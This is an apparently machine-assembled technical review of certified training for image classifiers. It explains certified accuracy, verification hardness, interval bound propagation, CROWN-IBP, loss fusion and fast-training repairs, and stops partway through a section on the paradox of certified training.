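# Certified accuracy from certified training, 2018 to 2026: progress, plateau and extrapolation

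## What does certified accuracy measure?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a program called a verifier can afterwards prove that small changes to an input do not alter the network's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. The field's main measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network gives the correct class for the image and every slightly altered version of it.

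Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that a network gets wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that changes too small for a person to notice could fool the best vision networks of the time with high probability, even on images they had previously classified correctly. Researchers proposed many defences, but attackers who adapted to them often succeeded, according to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark study of certified training. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the stated limit on the size of the change.

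### The ball around an image

The usual limit is the l-infinity ball. For an image x and a perturbation radius ε, the ball contains every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in every coordinate:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every j }

A coordinate is one colour channel of one pixel, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Researchers write the radius ε as a fraction of the 0 to 255 scale on which image files store brightness. At a radius of 2/255, an attacker may move every channel of every pixel at once, each by up to two steps in either direction. Work on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, mostly uses 2/255 and 8/255, while work on reduced versions of the larger ImageNet collection mostly uses 1/255.

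These radii are small to the eye, but each ball contains far too many images to check one by one. With five possible values for each color channel of each pixel, the ball of radius 2/255 around one CIFAR-10 image holds up to 5^3072 storable images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

The l-infinity ball is also a convention. Mądry and colleagues adopted it as a natural starting point and left richer notions of visual similarity to later work. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 10/255 does not change its content for a human viewer, but it takes the image outside even the 8/255 ball. A certificate for the ball gives no assurance about rotation, fog or a different camera.

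### Three accuracies for one network

Standard accuracy, also called natural or clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack-tested accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class everywhere in the ball. Ten imagined test images show how the three relate.

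| Images | Unmodified | Under attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | attack fails | finds a proof |
| 6 | correct | attack fails; no harmful change exists | runs out of time |
| 7 | correct | attack fails, but a harmful change exists | cannot find a proof |
| 8 and 9 | correct | attack succeeds | cannot find a proof |
| 10 | wrong | already wrong | cannot find a proof |

This network has a standard accuracy of 90%, an attack-tested accuracy of 70% and a certified accuracy of 50%. Its true robust share, the percentage of images with no harmful change anywhere in the ball, is 60%, but an experimenter cannot know that from the test results alone. The verification gap, attack-tested minus certified accuracy, is 20 points. Half of it comes from a weak attack (image 7) and half from a slow verifier (image 6).

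For any network, certified accuracy is at most attack-tested accuracy, which is at most standard accuracy, as long as the verifier is correct. The ball contains the unmodified image and everything the attack can try, so a proof for the whole ball covers both. An image survives the attack only if the network also classifies the unmodified version correctly. This order doesn't apply across different networks, and one network can have higher attack-tested accuracy while another has higher certified accuracy.

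### The verification problem

A classifier computes a score f_i for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin over a rival class i is f_y(x′) − f_i(x′). The verifier has to find the smallest margin over all rivals and all images in the ball:

m(x) = min of [ f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ] over all x′ in B(x, ε) and all i ≠ y

If m(x) is positive, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly and the image counts as certified. If m(x) is negative, the ball contains an adversarial example.

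The difficulty lies in the network's nonlinear units. Most networks in this field use the ReLU, a unit that passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the state of every ReLU is known (active or inactive), the rest is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no general shortcut is likely, because deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Their argument turns any instance of 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three alternatives each, into a network. For each clause with alternatives q1, q2 and q3, a small circuit computes

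1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The outputs add up to the number of clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT, and nobody knows a fast method for 3-SAT.

The original proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, and the part of the proof meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the proof with a circuit that outputs zero only when its input is exactly 0 or 1, and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer.

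*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier can be fast for every starting network, even on average over random noise added to every weight. Hard cases therefore need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The theorem is about the worst starting networks and leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify. It therefore doesn't rule out certified training, which steers a network towards the cases that a verifier can handle.

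### Verifiers and their time limits

An incomplete verifier uses relatively little compute to find a lower bound on the margin m(x). A positive bound proves that the margin is positive, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the margin may still be positive. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least compute, passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network. Linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines, usually gives tighter bounds but needs more compute.

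A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. Current ones use branch and bound. For example, suppose a toy network's margin is 0.5 + max(0, x′) − x′, for an input x′ between −1 and 1. A crude bound treats the two variable terms separately. The first is at least 0 and the second is at least −1, so the margin is at least −0.5, which is inconclusive. Branch and bound splits the problem at zero. For positive inputs the ReLU is active, the two terms cancel and the margin is exactly 0.5. For negative inputs the ReLU is inactive and the margin is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so one split is enough for a proof. In a real network the verifier may have to split many times, and each split can double the work.

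The verifier's effect on certified accuracy depends on the training method. Mao and colleagues ran verifiers of increasing power on the same CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255. For a network trained with IBP alone, the weakest verifier certified 54.22% of test images and the complete one 55.99%. For a network trained with MTL-IBP, a later method that mixes attacks with interval bounds, the weakest verifier certified 0.62%, a linear relaxation 23.31% and the complete verifier 64.41%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network. The choice between good complete verifiers seems to matter far less, since two of them disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at this radius.

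Certified accuracy can also depend on the verifier's time limit, because images left undecided don't count as certified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, where α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, had 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 658 of the 10,000 images undecided. The wider one had 60.28%, with 1,433 undecided. Any of the undecided images might be robust, so the true robust share is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

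A certified accuracy can also be wrong because the verifier, like any software, can have bugs and rounding errors. One of the contest's benchmarks contains planted adversarial examples that standard attacks struggle to find, so a verifier that reports such a case as proven must be wrong. Across the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, the winner, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Errors at α,β-CROWN's rate would hardly change a certified accuracy, but errors at NeuralSAT's rate could.

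### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Mądry and colleagues wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max of L(f_θ(x′), y) over x′ in B(x, ε) ]

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst image in the ball. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so every practical method uses a substitute.

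Adversarial training uses an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the ball and repeats a simple step: nudge every coordinate in the direction that raises the loss, then move any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. The loss at the final point x_adv can never exceed the true maximum. Early certified training instead feeds the margins from an incomplete verifier into the loss, and the result can never fall below the true maximum:

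L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ true maximum ≤ L computed from the verifier's bounds

Lowering the right-hand side limits how large the true maximum can be, but lowering the left-hand side does not, because the attack may miss a worse image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that PGD had found about the highest loss that attacks of its type can find, though, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

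An adversarially trained network can resist every attack in the test and still have almost no certified accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues reached a standard accuracy of 88.67% and an attack-tested accuracy of 72.41%. They put its certified accuracy at roughly zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample. If a quarter of a network's images were certifiable, the verifier would still fail on all ten about one time in eighteen. But the same check gave zero for all ten adversarially trained networks in the study, across three datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also takes it as a general rule that verifiers fail on such networks, despite years of progress in verification.

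The zero means only that no robustness was proved, and the PGD-trained network's true robust share could be anything up to 72.41%. The proof fails largely because of the number of unstable neurons, which are ReLUs that switch between active and inactive somewhere in the ball, because branch and bound has to split on them. Adversarial training produces fewer of them than ordinary training, but still too many for the proof to succeed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable neurons in an IBP-trained network as in one trained with an advanced form of adversarial training.

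### The images and the usual network

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet64 has 1,000, both with images of 64 by 64 pixels. Blind guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, 0.5% on TinyImageNet and 0.1% on ImageNet64, so a certified accuracy of 28% is 2.8 times chance on CIFAR-10 but 280 times chance on ImageNet64.

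Most results since 2021 come from CNN-7, a network of seven convolutional and linear layers. Every layer except the last feeds into batch normalization, a rescaling step that stabilizes training, and then into ReLUs. Mao and colleagues give its size as more than ten million parameters. With ordinary training, it reaches a standard accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet, where they used a version that needs slightly less computation. Sharing one architecture makes it easier to credit a gain to the training method, but it also means the results are mostly about one rather small network.

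### Other kinds of certificate

The certificates described so far are deterministic, meaning that the proof for a given image, network and l-infinity ball involves no chance. Two other kinds are common, and De Palma notes that both work best for l2 distance, the straight-line distance between images. A Lipschitz certificate bounds how fast the margin can change. If the margin at x is m and can fall by at most K per unit of distance, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of m/K. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. Its certificate holds only with a chosen high probability, and it applies to the noise-averaged classifier rather than the underlying network.

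The l2 percentages from these methods do not belong on one trend line with l-infinity results, because the balls have different shapes. On CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate needs a radius of about 0.43 to reach the corners of the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 and so cover the whole ball, and about 1.74 at 8/255. An l-infinity certificate at 2/255 covers an l2 ball of radius only 0.008. Results still differ widely when smoothing targets the l-infinity ball itself. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues, the best smoothed classifiers for each radius certified 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, while deterministic training with MTL-IBP reached 64.41% and 35.41%.

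## How do interval bound propagation and CROWN-IBP train a certifiable network?

Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the loss, so the bound and its gradient with respect to the weights must be recomputed for every batch. This rules out any verifier that needs minutes per image. The first practical methods differ mainly in how much tightness they give up for speed.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2018) derived their bound by enclosing every unstable ReLU in a convex region, which turns the search for the worst image into a linear program. Any admissible solution of that program's companion problem, its dual, gives a guaranteed bound. Wong and Kolter could therefore fix one dual solution instead of searching for the best, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues explain in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Zhang, Chen and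 colleagues noted in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that such linear relaxations could still slow training by a factor of hundreds.

Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev (2018) used abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that tracks a simple geometric shape large enough to contain every value a program can reach. One of their shapes was a box with sides parallel to the axes, and passing this box through a network is called interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP gives looser bounds than some other methods, but Gowal and colleagues used it to reach higher certified accuracy than those methods in most of the settings they tried, apparently because interval bounds are easier to optimize.

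### Passing a box through the layers

IBP stores a centre μ and a radius r for every neuron, and guarantees that the neuron's value lies between μ − r and μ + r. At the input, the centre is the image and every radius is ε.

A linear or convolutional layer computes z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the constant offsets. Write each input as x_j = μ_j + d_j, where d_j is at most r_j in size. Then output number i is

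z_i = (Wμ + b)_i + Σ_j W_ij d_j

The last sum is largest when every d_j has its full size r_j and the same sign as its weight, and smallest when every sign is reversed. The new centre and radius are therefore

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. These are two matrix multiplications instead of the usual one, so the bounds cost about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

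The ReLU rule is simpler. A lower bound l becomes max(0, l) and an upper bound u becomes max(0, u), because a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. For example, an interval from −2 to 2 becomes 0 to 2.

Both rules give exact bounds for each neuron taken separately, as long as the layer's inputs can take every combination of values in their box. After the first layer, the inputs usually can't, so the bounds start to loosen.

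### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, both equal to 1, and a radius of 1, so that x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 2. The hidden layer computes

h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2

a1 = max(0, h1) and a2 = max(0, h2)

and the output layer computes a score for the correct class y and a score for one rival i:

f_y = a1 + a2 + 1.5 and f_i = 2 a2

At the unmodified input, the scores are 3.5 and 0, so the margin is 3.5. The hidden layer's bounds have centre (2, 0) and radius (2, 2).

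| Quantity | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| h2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| a1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| a2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| f_y | 1.5 to 7.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| f_i | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| margin f_y − f_i | −2.5 to 7.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 |

The true margin is a1 − a2 + 1.5. It equals 2x2 + 1.5 when x1 is at least x2 and x1 + x2 + 1.5 otherwise, so it never falls below 1.5 and the network is robust. IBP cannot certify this because its lower bound is −2.5, which is negative.

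Two errors produce this result. The first is that the bound of −2.5 uses two values of the same neuron at once, since f_y is lowest when a2 = 0 and f_i is highest when a2 = 2. Gowal and colleagues removed this error by eliding the last layer, or merging the final linear layer with the subtraction before computing any bound. Applying the interval rule to the merged expression, a1 − a2 + 1.5, gives a lower bound of 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5.

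The remaining error comes from the hidden layer. The neuron a1 is 0 only at the input (0, 0), and a2 is 2 only at the input (2, 0). The hidden layer's box still includes the corner where a1 is 0 and a2 is 2, although no input reaches it. In a deep network, this extra volume enlarges the next layer's box, which adds more of its own.

Training can remove the problem by changing the network's weights. If the weight in f_i falls from 2 to 1.5, the margin becomes a1 − 0.5 a2 + 1.5. Its true minimum is still 1.5, but the IBP bound rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so IBP now certifies the input. IBP training pushes the weights towards such values across the whole network.

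### The loss and its two schedules

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins over the rival classes:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−margin_i)), summed over all rivals i

Gowal and colleagues computed the loss from the worst scores that the bounds allow, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. In the example, the loss is 0.03 at the unmodified input, 0.20 at the true worst case, and 0.97 with the elided IBP bound. The last figure is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it can exceed the true value, as it does here.

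The bounds are simple functions of the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can lower this loss. Zhang and colleagues describe IBP as training a second ReLU network that shares its weights with the original network and takes two images as input, x − ε and x + ε. The second network classifies an example correctly if and only if IBP certifies the original network on that example.

The full loss mixes the clean loss with the certified one:

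L = κ × (loss on the unmodified image) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

The weight κ starts at 1, which makes the first stage ordinary training. κ then falls linearly to 0.5 or 0, and a higher final value favours standard accuracy. In later CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues lowered κ from 1 to 0.5 instead of holding it at 0. This raised the standard accuracy of their own method from 45.98% to 54.53% and lowered its certified accuracy from 33.06% to 30.45%.

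The second schedule raises the radius ε from 0 to its target. At a radius of 0, the box is a single point and both parts of the loss are equal. As the radius grows, the network can adjust its weights while the bounds are still informative. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps. The first 5,000 were a warm-up without perturbations, and the radius increased over the next 50,000. They set the final training radius 10% above the test radius because training at a larger radius helped the network generalize to new images.

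Without the radius schedule, no network trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that always answers "one" gets the same score, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. Gowal and colleagues attribute the need for careful scheduling mainly to intermediate intervals becoming extremely wide in larger networks. The certified loss is then very large whatever the image shows, and a network can reduce it by ignoring the image.

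The other parts of the training method matter less, and their effect shrinks as the network grows. The next table gives median certified accuracy under IBP on the same MNIST task, over ten training runs that all used the radius schedule. Runs without cross-entropy used softplus instead, which earlier methods had applied to each incorrect class separately.

| Loss and last layer | Small network | Medium | Large |
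|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 69.91% | 79.76% | 81.68% |
| Softplus, last layer elided | 73.79% | 80.04% | 81.97% |
| Cross-entropy | 74.33% | 81.90% | 83.61% |
| Cross-entropy, last layer elided | 75.06% | 81.98% | 83.67% |

Elision added almost four points to the small network with the softplus loss but only 0.06 points to the large network with cross-entropy. A large network can apparently learn weights for which the extra looseness does little harm.

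### How far the network adapts

A complete verifier can measure how loose the interval bounds remain after training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 31.56% of test images with IBP and 32.04% with a much slower method based on integer programming, so the remaining looseness made little difference. At 2/255 the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%, so IBP failed to certify nearly 6% of test images that the slower method could.

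Networks trained with IBP adapt to interval bounds specifically, so a bound that is tighter on most networks can be looser on them. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with IBP and then tried to verify them with CROWN, a linear relaxation. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP certified 89.32% of images, CROWN 34.74%, and the bound of Wong and Kolter only 2.23%. CROWN did worse than IBP partly because it bounds a ReLU from below with a sloping line that can drop below zero, while IBP excludes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

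Zhang and colleagues, who included Gowal, disclosed that IBP's 31.56% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had required an additional adversarial loss, computed on images found by PGD, that is missing from the published recipe and the formula above. Without this loss, IBP certified 26.48%, about five points less. Later methods made the adversarial loss central.

IBP's clearest advantage was its speed. Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch, a full pass over the training images, for the small MNIST network on a single graphics processor (GPU).

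| Training method | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 |
| IBP | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 8.5 |
| Linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues, with random projections to save time | about 120 |

IBP was faster per epoch than adversarial training, but it needed many epochs. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 cores of Google's AI chips. A shorter run of 350 epochs with smaller batches reached 28.30% certified accuracy at 8/255, almost four points less than the full run.

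### CROWN-IBP: tighter bounds while the network is still unprepared

IBP's bounds are loosest early in training, before the network has adapted to them, which is also when a poor training signal does the most damage. CROWN-IBP (Zhang et al.) uses a linear relaxation during this phase, then gradually switches to interval bounds.

Each step begins with an ordinary IBP pass, which gives every hidden neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u. A neuron whose bounds have the same sign is stable, and its ReLU is simply a straight line. For an unstable neuron with input z, two lines enclose the ReLU:

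αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's two end points. The lower line's slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. CROWN sets it to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small.

The second pass runs backwards from the margin. At each ReLU it substitutes the lower line if the neuron enters the margin with a positive coefficient and the upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the preceding linear layer and continues until only the input coordinates remain. In the worked example, the margin is a1 − a2 + 1.5. The input h1 is never negative, so a1 equals h1. The neuron a2 has a negative coefficient and bounds of −2 and 2, so its upper line is 0.5 h2 + 1. This gives

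margin ≥ h1 − (0.5 h2 + 1) + 1.5 = 0.5 x1 + 1.5 x2 + 0.5

Both inputs are at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the input is certified. Elided IBP gave a lower bound of −0.5. The new bound is tighter because x1 and x2 stay in the formula until the end, so the contributions of x1 through h1 and h2 partly cancel. Interval bounds would have used the worst case for each contribution separately.

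A weight β combines the two bounds inside the loss:

margin bound = (1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound

Any such average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. The weight β starts at 1 and falls to 0 while ε rises, so the last part of training is pure IBP. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where linear relaxation had done better than IBP. On the normal schedule, the average difference between the two bounds shrank to nearly zero as the network learned to make the intervals tight.

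The main benefit of CROWN-IBP over IBP was reliability. Zhang and colleagues trained many different architectures with both methods and reported the best, median and worst certified accuracy. For ten small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.4, trained without a clean loss, the medians were close, at 81.11% for IBP and 81.43% for CROWN-IBP, but the worst networks reached 62.58% and 75.44% respectively. For eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, with κ falling to 0.5, the worst IBP run had a certified accuracy of only 2.07%, against 23.34% for the worst CROWN-IBP run. Reporting only the best of several runs would hide most of this difference.

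### What a step costs

A full linear relaxation would give even tighter bounds because it also uses backward passes to bound the hidden neurons. But it needs one backward pass per hidden neuron, and the large CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has about 230,000. CROWN-IBP instead bounds the hidden neurons with interval propagation and runs backward passes only for the margins, of which a ten-class problem has nine.

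For a network with L layers of n neurons each and K classes, an ordinary forward pass takes on the order of Ln² operations. Zhang and colleagues derived the following operation counts for the bounds.

| Bound | Order of operations | Extra factor over a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Ln² | a constant, about 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | Ln²K | number of classes |
| Full linear relaxation | Ln²(Ln + K) | roughly layers × neurons per layer |

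CROWN-IBP took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP on ten-class problems, partly because it needs the backward pass only while ε rises. Training one of the wider MNIST networks took 17 minutes with IBP, 61 minutes with CROWN-IBP and almost 45 hours with the method of Wong and colleagues.

The factor K is tolerable for ten classes but a serious obstacle for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet or the 1,000 of ImageNet64. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu et al., 2020) removed the factor with a technique called loss fusion.

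Loss fusion uses the fact that training needs a bound on a single number, the loss, and not on every margin. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of

S = Σ exp(−margin_i), summed over all K classes

where the correct class has a margin of 0 over itself and contributes 1. The logarithm rises with S, so an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss. Xu and colleagues therefore treat S as the network's only output. They replace each exponential with a straight line above it, add the lines into one linear function of the scores, and run a single backward pass from there. They proved that the bound has the same asymptotic cost as IBP or an ordinary forward pass, whatever the number of classes.

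The fused bound is also tighter. Suppose a three-class network has margins of 1 + x and 1 − x over the other two classes, where x is between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives a loss of log(1 + 1 + 1), or 1.10, but the margins can't both be 0 at the same x. In the fused calculation, the terms in x cancel when the two lines are added, and the bound is 0.76, which equals the true maximum loss in this example.

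CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did not always train well on short schedules. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared it with plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training CNN-7 for 160 epochs with each method. Certified accuracy was 32.99% with IBP and 30.33% with the fused version, so a tighter bound at each training step does not guarantee higher certified accuracy.

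### Repairing the start of training

By 2020 each training step took little compute, but training schedules were still long. Xu and colleagues used 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, including 900 for warm-up. Shi and colleagues traced the need for long schedules to two problems that appear early in IBP training, and fixed both.

The first fault lies in the random weights with which training begins. Consider the average width of the intervals in a layer whose neurons each have n inputs. The rule r′ = |W| r multiplies the width by n times the average absolute weight, and the ReLU before the layer halves it on average, because random intervals are as likely to fall on the negative side as on the positive. From one layer to the next, the width therefore changes by a factor of

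(n/2) × average |W|

Standard initialization methods choose weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. That suits an ordinary forward pass, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only like √n. The interval radius is a sum of absolute values, so nothing cancels and the sum grows like n. With Xavier initialization, a common default, each layer multiplies the radius by √n/4. Shi and colleagues gave the example of an untrained four-layer network whose layers have 27, 576, 576 and 43,264 inputs per neuron. The formula gives factors of about 1.3, 6, 6 and 52, so the intervals grow more than 2,000-fold before training.

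IBP initialization fixes this by drawing the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, which makes the factor exactly 1 for any n.

The second fault, which develops during training, is that IBP favors inactive neurons. A ReLU that is inactive throughout the ball always outputs 0, so its interval has zero width. A network with too many inactive neurons has little capacity left to distinguish images. Shi and colleagues found that the imbalance between active and inactive neurons grew worse with shorter warm-ups.

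Batch normalization counteracts this by shifting each layer's values towards an average of 0 before the ReLU, so fewer neurons end up entirely on the negative side. Earlier certified networks used it in some layers or not at all. Shi and colleagues placed it after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the output. They computed the shift and scale from the unmodified images and applied them to the interval bounds as well.

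They also added two penalties to the loss during warm-up. The tightness penalty applies when the average interval width in a layer exceeds the width at the input by more than a set tolerance. The balance penalty applies when always-active and always-inactive neurons contribute too unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both penalties shrink to zero as ε rises to its target, so the final phase is again plain IBP.

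Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 160 epochs with different combinations of the repairs to separate each repair's effect. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Batch normalization | IBP initialization | Penalties | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | none | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| convolutional layers only | no | none | 42.79% | 30.79% |
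| every layer | no | none | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| every layer | yes | none | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| every layer | yes | tightness | 46.92% | 33.26% |
| every layer | yes | balance | 46.71% | 33.54% |
| every layer | no | both | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| every layer | yes | both | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Batch normalization accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained in certified accuracy, and nearly all of that came from applying it to the one hidden fully connected layer that earlier versions had not normalized. The new initialization lowered accuracy slightly without the penalties and raised it by about 0.8 points with both penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialization makes the network's outputs vary less, which can hinder the early phase that is still close to ordinary training, and that the penalties benefit from the tighter initial bounds.

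Computing time fell much more than accuracy rose. The following totals for CIFAR-10 are the timings that Shi and colleagues collected, multiplied by the number of GPUs used. The networks differ slightly in their batch normalization.

| Method | Epochs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, schedule of Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 101 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | 58 |
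| IBP with all repairs, Shi and colleagues | 160 | 2.6 |

Shi and colleagues report that they cut training time by a factor of 20 to 60 overall. The factor of 60 is relative to a method from the same year that combined CROWN-IBP with a different activation function and needed about 153 GPU-hours. Compared with plain IBP, the factor is about 17, and it comes entirely from the shorter schedule, since the repairs make each epoch slightly longer.

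Batch normalization alone seems to explain most of the reduction in training epochs. With normalization in every layer and no other fix, IBP certified 32.99% of images after 160 epochs, about the same as the 33.06% that Zhang and colleagues had reached with CROWN-IBP after 3,200. Batch normalization, a standard component that earlier networks had only partly used, could therefore provide much of what the long schedules and tighter early bounds had achieved on this task.

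## Why do certifiable networks lose so much ordinary accuracy?

In CTBENCH (Mao et al.), adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 lowers the standard accuracy of CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 from 91.27% to 78.71%, and IBP training lowers it to 48.51%. The two robust networks have almost the same attack-tested accuracy, 35.93% and 35.48%. IBP training therefore made the network provable at the expense of another 30 points of standard accuracy, without making it harder to attack. At 2/255, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by less than three points and IBP training lowers it by almost 24.

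Training with bounds tighter than interval bounds usually produces worse networks, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. It is a paradox because the looseness of interval bounds seems to explain the lost accuracy. A loose bound makes training guard against combinations of values that no image can produce, so a tighter bound should leave the network more freedom.

### Tighter bounds, worse networks

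Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, 2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they used it to certify an ordinarily trained MNIST network on test images at 100 radii and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

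| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound. The hybrid hBox tracks linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly but puts a box around every unstable ReLU. A tighter relaxation beat IBP in only one of six combinations of dataset and network, by 0.7 points.

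*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a small three-layer network with a complete verifier. IBP again had the highest certified accuracy at both radii on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, so a weak verifier does not explain the result.

Jovanović and colleagues give a short proof that tighter relaxations cannot be inherently worse. If one relaxation is at least as tight as another on every network, it certifies at least as many images with any given weights. This includes the weights that give the looser relaxation its highest possible certified accuracy, so the tighter relaxation's best result cannot be lower. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so weights at least as good as those from IBP training existed for hBox, but gradient descent did not find them.

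### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues traced the failure to two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity. Consider a single neuron with the output

ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1

where w is a weight that training can change. The true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. CROWN picks its lower line by comparing the neuron's bounds, here w − 1 and w + 1. If w is slightly negative, CROWN picks the flat line and its lower bound is 1, which is exact. If w is slightly positive, it picks the sloping line and the bound is w, which is close to 0. The bound falls from 1 to 0 although the network has hardly changed, and the gradient on one side contains no information about the value on the other. IBP gives a bound of 1 on both sides. In hBox, a similar jump occurs when a neuron becomes stable and an exact relation replaces its box. IBP and DeepZ have no jumps.

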